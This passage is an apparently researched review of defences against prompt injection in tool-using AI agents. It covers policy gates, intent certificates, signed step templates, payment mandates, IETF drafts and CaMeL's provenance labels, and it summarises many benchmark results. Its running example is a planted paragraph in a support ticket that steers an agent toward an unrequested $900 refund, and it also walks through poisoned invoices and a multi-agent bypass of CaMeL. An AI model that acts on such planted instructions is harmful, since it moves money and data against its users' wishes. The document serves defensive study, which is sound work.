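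Mellafe Zuvic's audit examines defaults, and he does not present its findings as software vulnerabilities. Developers can add their own checks or ask a person to approve calls. He did not examine the software on Stripe's servers, where merchants have other controls. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, a merchant can require a designated reviewer to approve every refund or change of bank account. The merchant can also require this approval for payouts made with keys marked as belonging to agents.

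Other platforms provide a gate that can check argument values, but the operator still has to write a suitable rule. The sample policy in AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* permits refunds below $1,000, and the gate blocks any call that no policy permits. In the tutorial's tests, a $500 refund should pass and a $2,000 refund should fail. The $900 refund from ticket 4812 would also pass, because the policy checks only the amount.

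### How ScopeGate decides

Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate also checks where the money is going. It applies the operator's policy to each call in this order:

1. The tool must be on the operator's list.
2. Each restricted argument, such as an account number, must be one of the values the operator has approved for it.
3. If the tool moves money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
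4. If the tool requires an idempotency key, the surrounding software must have supplied one. This is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request, so that it doesn't pay twice.

The call runs only if it passes every check, and ScopeGate treats any error as a refusal.

The third check requires the amount to be within the range, so it rejects NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for undefined results. An earlier version rejected only amounts above the ceiling, and it let NaN through because any greater-than comparison with NaN is false.

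ScopeGate's protection depends on Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of the policy may come from model output. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation. These requirements exclude both an account list that an agent helped compile and a policy that the gate downloads during the session over a connection the model can use.

AWS offers to turn a sentence such as "Only allow refunds under 1000 dollars" into a policy. If a language model does the conversion, this would break the rule, which also covers drafting. Sankar and colleagues drafted their policies with a language model and corrected them by hand. This approach seems safe from injection if no attacker can write any of the drafting model's input and the policy is fixed before the agent starts. The draft could still contain errors. Sankar and colleagues proved that their gate applies its rules correctly, but they acknowledge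 that the proofs would not reveal a rule that the draft got wrong or left out.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate in three ways:

- He wrote 48 unauthorised calls, using tricks such as invisible characters, lookalike letters, wrong data types and misspelled tool names. ScopeGate allowed none of them.
- He had a GLM-5.2 model attack the gate for 40 rounds and told it why each call had failed. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate refused all 29. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed.
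- He ran ten legitimate calls from two models, and ScopeGate refused none.

He says the first two results apply only to these attacks and this budget, and wants outside testers to try longer attacks and other methods. The ten legitimate calls are weak evidence that ScopeGate rarely refuses legitimate calls, because a gate that wrongly refused one in four would still allow all ten about 6% of the time. The tests also used policies written for the experiment, so they don't show how hard it would be to maintain lists of approved values for a real business.

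### Should the model know that the gate refused?

Mellafe Zuvic gave the attacking model the reason for each refusal, whereas KAIJU's gate returns only a generic error when it blocks a call, as if the tool had failed. Guerin and Guerin argue that a model given the reason can rephrase a command, switch tools or probe for the limits of the policy.

Whether the reason for a refusal helps an attacker depends on how exact the rule is. A refusal from ScopeGate might reveal that an account was not approved, but the attacker still couldn't add it to the list. In the earlier notation, reasons can help an attacker find calls already in *R*₂(*c*), but they can't add any. KAIJU's patterns for shell commands are less exact, so its *R*₂(*c*) may include destructive commands that the patterns don't recognise, and reasons could guide an attacker to these. Hiding the reasons would only slow the search, because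 KAIJU's code is public and an attacker can study the patterns directly.

Hiding a refusal can also encourage a model to look for a way around it. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, tested nine models on tasks where a second tool could achieve the same effect as the one that failed. When the failure message contained no advice on what to do next, every model switched tools less often after an explicit policy denial than after a technical fault. The models treated a failure with no stated reason much like a technical fault.

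This is a concern for KAIJU, which automatically looks for alternatives when a call fails. A model may propose different arguments or another tool, and the new call goes through the same gate. The search is harmless if the gate detects the forbidden effect every time, but not if another tool can produce that effect with a lower impact rating. Lian and colleagues recommend that a gate record the effect it denied and block any later call that would produce it. They also advise against including recovery suggestions in a denial, because models often follow them to complete the forbidden action another way.

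Honest agents also work better when they know what went wrong. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with one that named the violated rule and hinted at how to satisfy it, such as by asking the customer for confirmation. In customer-service tasks with no attacker, the fuller message reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and increased the number of denied actions that agents later carried out properly from 34 to 48. These hints explain how to meet the rule, unlike the ones Lian and colleagues warn about, which explain how to avoid it.

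Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, made a similar comparison under attack. In their system, a language model answers fixed questions about each call, and fixed rules use the answers to allow or deny it. They ran 70 attack cases with three kinds of feedback:

| Feedback after a denial | User tasks completed | Attacks that achieved their aim |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasons | 60.0% | 0% |
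| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 0% |
| No message | 50.0% | 2.9% |

The 2.9% represents only two cases, too few to show that silence helps attackers. But the experiment gives no sign that full reasons helped them.

A better reason to withhold some details is that a refusal can disclose private information even when the agent receives no data, as Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering*. The refusal might reveal that a protected record exists, and a manipulated agent could pass that on in a later call. A gate can avoid this by describing the problem with the call without confirming anything about the data. For example, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a gate that returns an instruction not to email outside addresses because the message depends on both sensitive data and untrusted text.

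On this evidence, it is usually safe for a gate with exact rules to tell the model which rule a call broke. If the full explanation would reveal too much, the software can show it to the user without adding it to the model's input.

### Ticket 4812 under the two gates

Under KAIJU, whether the $900 refund to ACCT-7730 goes through depends on the impact rating the shop's developers give refunds. A human operator normally has a ceiling of 1. If the developers rate a refund as an ordinary write, with an impact of 1, the gate allows it. If they rate it at 2, the gate refuses this refund, but it also refuses every legitimate one unless someone authorises an override.

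A call's impact rating can depend on its arguments, so the developers could rate refunds of up to $50 at 1 and larger ones at 2. That would keep the shop's limit on goodwill payments without asking the model for a reason. Under the normal ceiling, the attacker could get at most $50 from each refund.

KAIJU's outside service could also look up which account paid for the order and refuse a refund to any other. It would have to take the order number from the shop's record of the ticket, not from the model.

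ScopeGate works well for the merchant's payout account, because the operator can approve a single account and the gate will refuse all others. But a shop pays refunds to thousands of customers, so a shop-wide list would have to include all their accounts. If the attacker is a customer, ACCT-7730 is on the list. The amount is below $1,000, so ScopeGate would allow the refund if the software supplied an idempotency key. ScopeGate checks each restricted argument against a separate list, so a shop-wide list can't require the account to belong to the customer on this ticket.

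The shop could solve this by creating a separate policy for each session. Before the model reads the ticket, ordinary software would look up the order and approve only the account that paid for it. This follows Mellafe Zuvic's rule, because the account number comes from the shop's own data and stays fixed during the conversation.

With such a policy, an attacker can't use planted text to send the money to a different account or raise the amount above the ceiling. This holds for any model, even those in Mellafe Zuvic's sweep that attempted the unauthorised action in every trial. The shop can also work out the most it could lose on one refund without estimating how often attacks succeed.

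Limiting the total refunded is harder. ScopeGate's ceiling applies to each call, so two refunds of $900 could both pass. If the software derives the idempotency key from the original charge, the payment service can detect that the second refund is a repeat. The gate could also keep a history of calls. For example, Sankar and colleagues' rules can allow a change to an order only once.

### An unrequested refund to the genuine payer

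Suppose the customer who filed ticket 4812 paid $900 for a camera from ACCT-7730. The shop charged them once and delivered the camera. According to the planted paragraph, they were charged twice, and the model proposes a $900 refund to the same account.

ScopeGate allows the refund, even with a separate policy for the session, because refunds are on the list of tools, the account is the one that paid, the amount is below the ceiling, and the software has supplied a key. KAIJU also allows it if the shop rates a refund at 1 and the outside service checks only the account. The customer keeps the camera and gets the money back, although the employee only asked for a summary.

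The operator could require the billing record to show two charges, but the shop also gives refunds for damaged goods and lost parcels, and the record contains no evidence of either. Each valid reason for a refund would need its own source of evidence.

Even a complete set of such rules could allow a refund that nobody requested. If the shop had charged the customer twice, it would owe $900, and the gate would allow the refund. But the employee might have a reason to wait, for example because the customer's bank was already reversing one of the charges.

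*MetaPermit*, by Ma and colleagues, describes a similar problem. Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob, but Eve has planted a note telling the agent to send the money to her instead. Fixed rules for the payment tool can't distinguish the two transfers unless they list every legitimate recipient. If Eve has also received legitimate payments from Alice, both names are on the list, and the gate treats the transfers alike.

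Better enforcement would not solve this. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a formally verified gate for agents, notes that a gate cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy. For ticket 4812, the missing requirement is that the employee asked for a refund. The operator wrote the policy before the employee made any request, so the policy has to permit every refund an employee might legitimately want.

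## Can the user's own request become a limit that injected text cannot widen?

The employee asks the assistant for a summary. The attacker didn't write that request, and it reaches the shop's server before the model reads any of ticket 4812. If ordinary software turned the request into a limit at that point, the gate could refuse a refund the employee didn't ask for, even one that goes to the right account and stays below the ceiling.

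A program can interpret the user's request and derive such a limit from it, or the user can write the limit out and sign it.

### A certificate for one request

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, describe a server that derives an "intent certificate" from each request, recording what the request justifies. The certificate lists the kinds of action that the request permits and forbids, such as reading, creating, deleting or exporting, and limits which resources the agent may touch and what effects it may have. It is tied to one user and one session, and includes an expiry time and a confidence score for the interpretation of the request.

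The server takes authority only from the authenticated user's message and trusted details about it. Attachments, web pages, tool outputs, the model's earlier answers and its stored memory can inform the agent's plan, but they can't add to the certificate. The certificate is therefore based on expressed intent, meaning what the user wrote or selected, not on the model's account of its own action. Zhu and Wang do not treat it as proof of what the user had in mind.

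Their system sits in front of an existing gate called OpenPort, which enforces the operator's standing permissions and turns risky changes into drafts for a person to review. For a request *u*, the permissions in force during the session must satisfy

*P*_session(*u*) ⪯ *P*_static

where ⪯ means "no more permissive than". The server first removes unneeded tools from the list the model sees. It then compares each call the model makes with the certificate.

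Suppose an agent has standing permission to read, create, export and delete records, and a user asks it to show this period's records and summarise any anomalies. The certificate permits reading and summarising only the current period's records, and rules out exports and changes. The model's tool list omits the export tool, and the server rejects the call if the model tries it anyway. An attachment containing an instruction to export everything may lead the model to attempt the export, but it can't change the certificate. When a user does ask for an export, the certificate has to limit the rows, dates and resources, and the export goes to a person for review.

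For the request "delete record rec-123 because it is a duplicate", the certificate permits deleting only that record. OpenPort calculates the deletion's effect in advance and ties its approval to the exact call. If the model switches to rec-124, the call falls outside the certificate, and if it switches after the approval, the call no longer matches the one OpenPort approved.

A request such as "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve" needs two certificates, because a single certificate for the whole job would let the model delete any record it found. The server issues the first for finding and showing the records, and the second for the deletion once the user has picked a record.

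In the shop, "summarise ticket 4812" would produce a certificate that allows reading one ticket and changing nothing. It would block the $900 refund to ACCT-7730, the refund that passed ScopeGate's checks to the customer who really did pay for the camera, and the honestly labelled $40 goodwill payment. The gate could block all three without checking whether the shop owed anyone money.

### What holds if the server misreads the request

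The server allows a call *a* only if the standing policy and the certificate both permit it:

allow(*a*) = static(*a*) ∧ certificate(*u*, *a*)

A bad certificate therefore can't authorize anything that the standing policy forbids, even if an attacker controls the program that writes the certificates, as long as every call goes through the gate. Adding caveats to a macaroon is safe for the same reason.

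It does not follow that a permitted call is within what the user asked for. If the interpreter reads "summarise" as "export", the certificate stays inside the standing policy and permits the export. To confine the agent to the request, Zhu and Wang need two more conditions:

- The certificate must be no broader than the request.
- The server's estimate of what a call will do must be at least as large as the call's real effect.

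The estimate can fail for commands such as `make clean`, and the condition on the certificate is also hard to meet. The correct limit for "summarise ticket 4812" is fairly obvious, but "resolve ticket 4812" might mean paying a refund or only writing a reply. When its confidence is low, Zhu and Wang's server asks for clarification instead of executing the action immediately. This is safe, but the employee then has to set the limit.

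An authenticated message can also contain a stranger's words. If the employee pastes the ticket's text into the request, the planted paragraph arrives as part of the employee's message, and the interpreter may derive permission for a refund from it. Keeping attachments in a separate channel doesn't help with pasted text.

### What happened when models wrote the certificates

Zhu and Wang first tested enforcement by itself on 176 synthetic tasks, of which 102 were legitimate and 74 were attacks or ambiguous requests. They counted a failure if the model could see a dangerous tool that the request didn't justify, or if the server accepted a call that went beyond the request. All 74 attacks and ambiguous requests failed under OpenPort alone, and none failed when they supplied correct certificates. The OpenPort result was almost inevitable because that gate shows the model every tool its standing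 permissions cover. No unsafe action took effect in either condition.

A smaller test on 12 tasks examined the two controls separately. Two of the seven attack or ambiguous tasks ended in an unsafe action when tool exposure was limited but the contents of calls were not checked, because a tool the task needs can still be called with a harmful value. Checking the contents prevented all of these unsafe actions, even when every tool was visible.

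Models wrote both the certificates and the calls in 306 end-to-end trials. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-Next-80B, which date from 2024 and 2025, each ran 34 tasks three times. No unsafe action took effect in the 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, but the server accepted 40 unsafe drafts. The rate of accepted unsafe drafts in these trials was 9.1% for Llama, 24.2% for GPT-OSS and 27.3% for Qwen. Zhu and Wang count these drafts as failures because they take up reviewers' time and a reviewer might approve one.

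The lack of unsafe executions is weak evidence that the certificates work, because none of the 108 legitimate trials ended in a completed action either. In 36 of them the agent produced a draft for review, and in 67 the model's call was malformed. A gate that executed nothing would have had the same safety record. Zhu and Wang also did not test OpenPort alone in these trials, so the certificates' own contribution is unknown.

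The accepted drafts show how the reading of a request goes wrong. In 24 of the 40, the attack inflated an amount and the certificate had no limit tight enough to catch it. In the other 16, poisoned text about a tool disguised a deletion as the creation of a record. In a separate test on 55 requests, the same models identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right limits on resources only 18% to 58% of the time. A safe certificate needs both. For "create a new entry for yesterday with amount 23.50", it has to allow the creation of an entry but exclude one for 2,350.

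Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules. They converted the names models had used for the same limit, such as `itemLimit` and `limit`, into one form, and rejected calls whose certificate lacked a usable limit.

| Rule applied to the recorded trials | Unsafe drafts accepted, of 198 | Legitimate drafts accepted, of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates as the models wrote them | 40 | 36 |
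| Strict check on the limits | 15 | 15 |
| Strict check and standardised comparison at the gate | 0 | 15 |

The rules that removed the unsafe drafts also removed 21 of the 36 legitimate ones. The researchers wrote these rules after studying the failures, so the rules would probably do worse on new tasks. Better models might read limits more accurately and recover some of the legitimate drafts, but the trials don't test that.

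### Two schemes with one name

ERROR_0x06 (2026), in *Intent-Based Access Control (IBAC)*, proposes a lighter design. One extra model call converts the user's request into a list of permissions, and an ordinary database lookup checks every tool call against the list. An essay on the same design, *Your AI Agent Has Root Access to Your Life. It Shouldn’t*, explains how the conversion works. A separate language model reads only the user's message and address book. If the user asks the agent to email Bob a summary of the meeting report, the list might be:

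```
file:read#/docs/meeting-notes.pdf
email:send#bob@company.com
```

If the report contains an instruction to forward it to another address, the agent may try, but the lookup finds no matching entry and blocks the email. Text in the report can't redefine who Bob is, because the parser has already taken his address from the user's contacts. The parser doesn't read recent files or calendar entries, where an attacker might have listed a hostile address as a colleague's. The address book needs the same protection, because an email program that saves every sender as a contact would let strangers into it.

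The design has a strict mode and a permissive mode, and the essay reports 240 attack runs in each on AgentDojo. Strict mode grants only what the user explicitly asked for. It blocked every attack, but agents completed only 33.3% of the tasks unaided. Permissive mode also grants whatever the task seems to imply, which raised unaided completion to 65.8% but let three attacks succeed. In all three, the parser had granted a broad permission, such as the right to email anyone, that also covered what the attacker wanted.

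According to the essay, strict mode would complete about 80% of tasks if users approved missing permissions on request, such as permission to search for a file. These approvals are a weak point because injected text can lead the agent to make a call that triggers an approval request, and the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

AEGIS also uses the abbreviation IBAC, but its gate reads the agent's own claims, so the two schemes give an attacker very different opportunities. To tell such products apart, a buyer has to ask who writes the intent and what that writer has already read.

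Some designs combine the two approaches. *Permission isn't purpose*, by Sinha and Zaharia, describes Databricks's Omnigent, in which the agent can draft the intent for a session but a person has to approve it, and the agent can't expand or remove it afterwards. This should work if the agent writes the draft before it reads any outside text. If it has already opened ticket 4812, the draft might include a refund, and the protection would depend on whether the employee noticed it.

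### Signing the steps in advance

If users write the limit themselves, an interpreter can't misread it. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS), a system for routine but sensitive work in companies and government. Before a job starts, a staff member lists its steps and signs the list with a private key. Each step is a template that names a tool, fixes some of its arguments, and restricts others, for example to a set of approved values. The model can plan and propose calls, but NCS runs only those that fit the current template.

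Suppose an employee has checked the billing record and wants to refund a duplicate charge of $42. The list could contain four templates:

```
T1: the job described in words (not executable)
T2: read ticket 4812
T3: refund charge 88213, $42
T4: send a reply to the customer on ticket 4812
```

One signature protects the whole list by means of a hash chain. A hash function *H* turns data of any length into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same code. The employee's software builds the chain from the last step backwards:

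*B*₄ = *T*₄ ‖ 0

*B*₃ = *T*₃ ‖ *H*(*B*₄)

*B*₂ = *T*₂ ‖ *H*(*B*₃)

*B*₁ = *T*₁ ‖ *H*(*B*₂)

head = *H*(*B*₁) ‖ 4 ‖ signature

The symbol ‖ joins two pieces of data, the zero (in practice a string of zeros) marks the end of the chain, and the 4 is the number of blocks, which the signature covers along with *H*(*B*₁). If someone changes $42 to $900 in *T*₃, the hash of *B*₃ changes and no longer matches the one in *B*₂. Correcting *B*₂ would change its hash too, and so on up to the head, which nobody can re-sign without the employee's key. The chain also prevents anyone from adding, removing or reordering steps, whereas any holder of a macaroon can add a caveat to it.

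When the job runs, NCS checks the signature on the head and stores *H*(*B*₁) as the hash it expects next. It then handles the blocks one at a time:

1. It computes the block's hash and compares it with the expected one. A mismatch ends the session.
2. If the hashes match, it releases the template in that block.
3. For an executable step, the model proposes a call, and NCS compares the call's tool and arguments with the template.
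4. If the call fits, it runs. The hash stored in the block becomes the next expected hash.

For a call *a* at step *i*, the gate's rule is

Gate(*a*) = allow only if Verify(head) = 1 ∧ Verify(*T*ᵢ) = 1 ∧ Satisfy(*T*ᵢ, *a*) = 1

The model influences only the last condition, and it can't change that condition's template. In the earlier notation, the released template is the context *c*, so an attacker who fully controls the model can reach only the calls that fit this template. While *T*₂ is active, the agent can read ticket 4812 and do nothing else. The planted paragraph may lead the model to request $900 at the next step, but *T*₃ accepts only $42.

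NCS compares arguments according to their type. Account numbers must match exactly. Recipients and invoice items can be in any order, but NCS also counts repeated invoice items because two identical lines may represent two purchases.

Planted text can still influence any part of a call that the template leaves open. *T*₄ lets the model word the reply, so planted text could lead the model to include a false promise. If a template accepted either of two payees, planted text could influence which one the model chose.

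### How NCS performed

Weng and colleagues tested four models on AgentDojo with and without NCS. They counted an attack as successful if the agent executed an unauthorised call or otherwise achieved the attacker's aim. In each cell below, the figure without NCS comes first.

| Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 83.3% → 75.0% | 55.6% → 69.4% |
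| GPT-4o mini | 44.4% → 8.3% | 50.0% → 44.4% | 41.7% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% → 0% | 69.4% → 75.0% | 63.9% → 75.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 58.3% → 58.3% | 30.6% → 50.0% |

The remaining 8.3% came from an attack that succeeded if the agent merely mentioned a particular hotel in its answer, without any unauthorised call.

A test on 85 financial cases was closer to the payout-account attack. The planted text changed the payee, account or amount but not the tool. Without NCS, the attack succeeded in every case against GPT-4o mini, in 51.8% against DeepSeek-Chat and in 9.4% against GPT-5 Reasoning. The last figure understates the model's vulnerability, because it produced a usable call in only 12 of the 85 cases, and the attack had altered eight of those. With NCS, no attack succeeded. The signed templates already contained the correct arguments, so the test confirms that the comparison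 works but doesn't show how often real staff could specify the arguments in advance.

Optimising the attack strings against the model raised their success rate on an undefended Llama 3 8B from 3% to 84%. With NCS, the model still requested the attacker's tool in 76% of cases, but those requests had no effect, so the success rate was 0%.

On 30 simulated office jobs from a benchmark called TheAgentCompany, the agent fully completed five jobs without NCS and four with it when there was no attack. When the researchers planted instructions in the workspace's files, the agent without NCS followed them in six jobs and fully completed one job. With NCS, it followed none and completed four. These samples are too small to estimate how much NCS would reduce job completion in ordinary use.

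The cryptography may not have contributed much to these results. Weng and colleagues also tested Progent, which checks calls against rules but doesn't require signed steps. With the model Kimi 2.6, both systems prevented every unauthorised call on AgentDojo, and neither completed more tasks than the other in every setting. The attackers planted text but did not try to forge an instruction, so checking the arguments was enough. Signatures matter more when instructions pass through machines that the company doesn't trust, or when someone later has to prove who approved a payment.

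NCS also suits a fairly narrow range of work: jobs with predictable steps but messy documents. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that if the inputs are fully structured, ordinary workflow software can do the job without a model. They place open-ended agents, such as research and coding assistants, out of scope because these choose their tools and arguments as they go. Their main example is a quarterly report, for which an agent gathers ledger, payroll and tax records, drafts the text, waits for a human review, and submits the result to named recipients. They suggest that an open-ended agent could have each step signed as it happens, for later auditing. These signatures would record what the agent did, but they wouldn't show that anyone had authorised it beforehand.

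### Signed limits on purchases

Shopping suits signed limits because buyers already think in terms of prices, shops and dates. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a draft specification (version 0.1) developed with Google, aims to provide cryptographic evidence that an agent's actions stayed within the scope a person delegated. It uses SD-JWTs, signed records whose holder can reveal some fields and hide others.

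Legal Context Protocol summarises the records as layers. An issuer signs a credential, valid for about a year, that ties the user's identity to a payment card or similar instrument. The user then signs an authorisation with constraints, such as limits on the amount. An agent that has read a hostile web page can't rewrite either layer, because it has neither signing key.

A more specific authorisation from the user leaves the agent less room to act. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has two kinds of payment mandate. An open mandate records constraints, such as a budget and the permitted payment methods, so the agent can buy something while the user is away. A closed mandate authorises a specific amount for a finalised checkout. If a user signs an open mandate for running shoes up to $200 from any shop, planted text could steer the agent to a worthless $199 pair from the attacker's shop,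 and the purchase would satisfy every constraint. A closed mandate that the user signs after seeing the final order would prevent this, but the user has to be there to sign it.

Mastercard has published a reference implementation with the specification. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, writes that Verifiable Intent and AP2 have gone to the alliance for standardisation. The details may therefore change.

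### Proposals at the IETF

Two individual drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, propose general formats for authorising an agent's actions. Both date from June 2026 and are due to expire in December. Anyone can submit a draft, and a submission carries no endorsement.

Jiang (2026), in *Intent Admission Assertions for Agentic Systems*, puts a checkpoint where a request enters the system. The checkpoint verifies who sent the request, consults a policy, and obtains the user's consent if the policy requires it. It then signs a short-lived assertion that contains a hash of the request. The service that performs the action must check the assertion again, including that the action and its parameters are within the approved scope and that no one has already used the assertion. Programs that pass the request along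 can't alter it or attach the assertion to a different request.

The draft is less strict about where a request comes from. Its "intent originator" can be an application, part of an operating system, or an agent, and a companion draft, *Intent Security* (2026), also counts agents as originators. If a manipulated agent originates a refund request, the assertion proves that this agent made the request and that the policy allowed it. The user would be involved only in the consent step, which is required only when the policy specifies it. A "prior grant" also counts as consent. To protect against injection, an operator would have to require fresh confirmation from the user for each sensitive action.

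*The Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) requires a person or organisation to sign the limits before the agent acts. The token names a class of action and its bounds, and expires after 512 seconds by default. An agent that delegates work must issue a token narrower than its own. The draft cites Hardy's confused deputy and says that a gate using these tokens will detect and block any deviation from the authorised action.

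That claim holds only for deviations that cross a bound. Williams's sample token lets an agent place orders of up to $5 million each for US shares on two exchanges. Planted text could lead the agent to buy $4.9 million worth of a stock whose price the attacker wants to raise, and the order would pass. The draft's research support is also thin. It relies on an eight-round study that xAI's chatbot Grok reviewed, and it acknowledges that some questions still need production data. Williams has a patent application pending on the framework, which could discourage others from adopting it.

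### Can anyone verify intent?

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that a system can verify whether an action follows rules but not whether it matches the user's intent, so calling intent "verified" is a category error. Software can predict whether a purchase will exceed a budget and confirm the answer afterwards, but nobody can confirm in the same way that the user wanted it, because the user's state of mind is unobservable. Later feedback is a poor substitute, since people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out.

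They consider Verifiable Intent's cryptography sound. It fixes the amount, merchant and time window, and it carries the user's open-ended instructions but is not presented as enforcing them. They object to the name because it could lead auditors, regulators and users to believe that the harder problem has been solved.

The best reply to Bhatia and Neuman's argument is that a signature proves who authorised which limits, and that nobody has changed them since. This is a claim about a record, so it can be true whatever the user was thinking. It is also what a gate needs to stop a stranger's text from widening the limits. The argument therefore counts against the label more than against the mechanism.

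The reply is stronger for some designs than for others. The user signs the limits in NCS and Verifiable Intent, but in Zhu and Wang's system a program derives them from the request, so the certificate proves only how the program interpreted the user's words. Showing the user the derived limits would help if they were short enough to read. An employee could quickly check "read ticket 4812, change nothing", but might approve a page of permissions without reading it.

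Bhatia and Neuman propose that systems report a pass or fail for the rules and, separately, an explicitly uncertain score for how well the action fits the user's intent. Actions that are harder to reverse would need a higher score. They concede that nobody has the ground truth needed to calibrate the score. Injected text could also raise any score that depends on what the agent has read. A gate could still use the score to require confirmation for a call within the signed limits, but not to allow a call outside them.

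Strict limits also have a drawback that attack tests don't measure. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user asks an agent to rent a flat. The agent pays a holding deposit, and then the letting agency's agent demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses both the flat and the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. NCS could cause a similar loss, because a failed check blocks later steps but doesn't undo earlier ones.

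Bhatia and Neuman propose that a permission should include instructions for undoing its effects where possible, and that the system should let the user choose before it accepts an irreversible loss. The description of that choice shown to the user would need to come from the gate's own records, because a manipulated agent might present the agency's demand as routine.

Even a limit that matches the request perfectly may leave out values that the agent has to find during the task. If the employee writes "refund the duplicate charge on ticket 4812", a certificate can permit one refund to that customer, but the model has to find the amount, which the planted paragraph gives as $900. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that certificates alone don't stop attacks on the details of an action the user has authorised. They write that the gate also needs information about where those details came from.

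## Can the gate decide by where each value came from?

A bookkeeper asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from the shop's packaging supplier. A thief has broken into the supplier's email and replaced the account number on the invoice. The agent picks the right tool and amount but sends the money to the thief. An intent certificate would permit this payment, because the bookkeeper asked for one payment to settle this invoice. Only the account number is wrong, and it looks like any other.

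Limits on actions control which calls can run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that an attacker who can't add a call to an agent's plan may still be able to change the values in existing calls. To prevent this, the gate needs to know where each value came from.

### A program written before the agent reads anything

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented a system called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between two models. A planner has access to tools but never reads outside text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

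In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a gap that the CaMeL paper found in that design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The planner then sends the requested document to the attacker.

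CaMeL closes the gap by labelling every value. With the invoice, it would work like this:

1. The planner reads the bookkeeper's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

```
invoice = read_latest_invoice("packaging supplier")
details = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", invoice)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
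```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It stores the invoice in a variable whose contents the planner never sees.
3. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns an account number and an amount in a fixed format. Planted instructions can change these two values, but they can't add a call.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The account number and the amount inherit the invoice's labels.
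5. Before `send_money` runs, the interpreter gives the call and its labels to a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny". If the policy requires the account number to come from the user, it denies the payment.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, set out the usual rules for combining labels. If a value *z* depends on *x* and *y*, then *z* is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are, and

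readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. A policy can therefore stop the agent from emailing the summary to Ana.

A model can't make a value trusted by calling it trusted, because the interpreter sets the labels, as *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) emphasises. This only works if the interpreter has no faults. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into a longer string.

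### Labels are not classical capabilities

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and Willison describes its capabilities as tags on variables. A tag records facts about a value, and a policy determines how those facts apply to each tool. Unlike a classical capability, a tag doesn't give its holder the right to use anything.

The protection is therefore only as good as the policies. *SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL's policies are specific to each tool. CaMeL's policy for `send_money` on the AgentDojo benchmark requires the recipient to come from the user but does not restrict where the amount comes from. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that this policy would miss. A user asks an agent to pay Joe back for a bouquet, and the agent looks up the price on a web page where an attacker has planted a higher one. The user named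 Joe as the recipient, so the policy allows the inflated payment.

A label also stays attached to the account number when the agent passes it from the invoice to the payment call, whereas a capability for reading the invoice doesn't control what the agent does with the text afterwards. Rajani and colleagues proposed this kind of label tracking for attacks in which a deputy misuses a capability it legitimately holds.

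### What has the choosing model read?

An ordinary agent computes its call as *f*(*T*, *U*), where *T* is trusted input and *U* is untrusted text. CaMeL's planner computes its program as *f*(*T*), so an attacker could rewrite the whole invoice without changing the program.

The gate can therefore treat a model's choice of action as the user's only if that model has read nothing but trusted text. Such a model may still misunderstand the request, but no stranger can have steered it.

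Kolluri and colleagues express the condition as a rule that a gate can check. The model's context has a label ℓ, which becomes untrusted when the model reads anything untrusted. A call to tool *f* with arguments labelled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ may run if

ℓ ⊑ π_*f* and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every *i*

Here π_*f* and πᵢ are the labels the policy requires, and for trust, ⊑ means "at least as trusted as". The label ℓ covers the decision to make the call, and the labels ℓᵢ cover the values in it. The policy for a refund tool could require a trusted context and a trusted account number but accept an untrusted note to the customer.

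A system can break the condition when one agent passes text to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the applicants' records from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never showed this text to its own planner, but it put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated the request as coming from its user and added the email to its program.

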